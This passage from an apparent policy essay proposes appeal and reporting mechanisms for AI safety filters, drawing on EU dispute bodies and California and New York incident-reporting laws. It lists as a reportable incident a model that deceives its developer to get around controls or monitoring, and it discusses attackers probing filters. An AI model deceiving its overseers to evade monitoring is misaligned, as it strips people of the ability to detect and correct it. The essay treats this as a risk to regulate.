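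Even the 59% comes from an unrepresentative set of cases. At least a third of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe could review came from three organizations that campaign against hate speech, and it sided with them 68% of the time. Such groups know the platforms' rules and search for violations, so they find misses that ordinary users might not report. An AI filter's misses are harder to find this way because dangerous answers appear in private conversations, not public posts.

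Developers can use reversal rates to decide which rules to examine first. Appeals Centre Europe reversed 65% of the removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods, but 43% of those under rules on harassment. The samples were small, about 100 and 40 cases, and different kinds of people may appeal in each category. But a similar gap between two rules in an AI filter would be a good reason to examine the rule with the higher reversal rate.

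In November 2026, an outside study for the European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, concluded that the system of dispute bodies works but needs clearer law and better cooperation. The five problem areas it identified included the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

### Incident-reporting laws

A developer could adopt all six parts voluntarily, but some laws already require AI companies to tell the government about serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four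 kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

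A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon.

A wrongly blocked question is not a critical safety incident. The poison instructions would not be one either, unless they contributed to harm on that scale. The 11 months in which Anthropic's biology classifiers were inactive on contractors' chats also do not seem to qualify. The fourth category concerns a model that deceives its developer, so it does not cover a user who tricks the filter.

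New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also counted a critical failure of technical controls as reportable if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of severe harm, which could have covered a filter that stopped working. Later amendments brought the definition of a reportable incident close to California's, so an ordinary filter error probably won't be reportable in New York either.

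SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, which would help with filter errors because no developer's filter controls that channel. Lawmakers could extend it to less serious failures, such as a period in which a biology filter was switched off, or a confirmed case in which the filter missed usable weapons instructions. They would need to set the threshold carefully, because a duty to report every miss would make the serious cases hard to find.

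### Attackers, thieves and floods of appeals

Attackers learn from a notice that their attempt failed, but a reason code adds little. With eight codes, each carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and an attacker who asked about toxins already expects the biology code. A classifier score would help attackers far more, so the developer should give users the code and keep the score for reviewers.

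The DSA makes a narrow exception for the users most likely to exploit an explanation. Services don't have to give reasons when they remove deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is mostly spam. An AI developer could similarly withhold the code from accounts that repeatedly probe the filter, while still telling them about the block. The developer should record each decision to withhold a code so that the independent reviewer can check whether the exception is being abused.

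The restricted storage would be a target for thieves because it would hold the most sensitive conversations in one place. But it could be fairly small. A filter that handles a million requests a month and flags 5,000 would accumulate 30,000 exchanges over a six-month appeal period, compared with six million if the developer kept everything. Reports of misses would add to that total, and random audits would need a separate sample. The developer can encrypt the files, record who opens them, and delete each one when its appeal period ends.

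An AI developer shouldn't store some kinds of evidence. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, and a developer would have to send such cases to an organization legally permitted to handle them. Customers with zero data retention agreements could keep their own copies for an appeal, though the developer would then depend on them to produce the evidence.

Floods of appeals are a real risk. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), who work with a group of online platforms on these disputes, blame the lack of fees. In the laboratory experiment that inspired the EU's system, outside appeals made platforms' decisions more accurate, but participants paid a fee that they got back only if they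 won. The DSA allows a nominal fee, but users can choose among 11 dispute bodies, and competition has driven the fee to zero.

A refundable fee would discourage careless appeals, but it would also discourage people with little at stake. The pharmacology student would be unlikely to pay ten euros to contest one blocked question, even though the appeal could reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. The DSA has a better remedy for deliberate abuse. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

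Reviewers also don't need to read every appeal to find a bad rule. If 100,000 arrive in a week, they can pick accounts at random and read one appeal from each. The number they need to estimate the share of justified appeals to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is at most

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

Sampling accounts instead of appeals stops one person who files 50,000 appeals from dominating the sample. Someone with thousands of accounts could still distort it, but reviewers judge what the filter blocked, so the number of appeals alone can't overturn a rule. Most people who appealed would have to wait for an individual decision, but if the sample shows that the rule is wrong, the developer can correct it for all of them at once.
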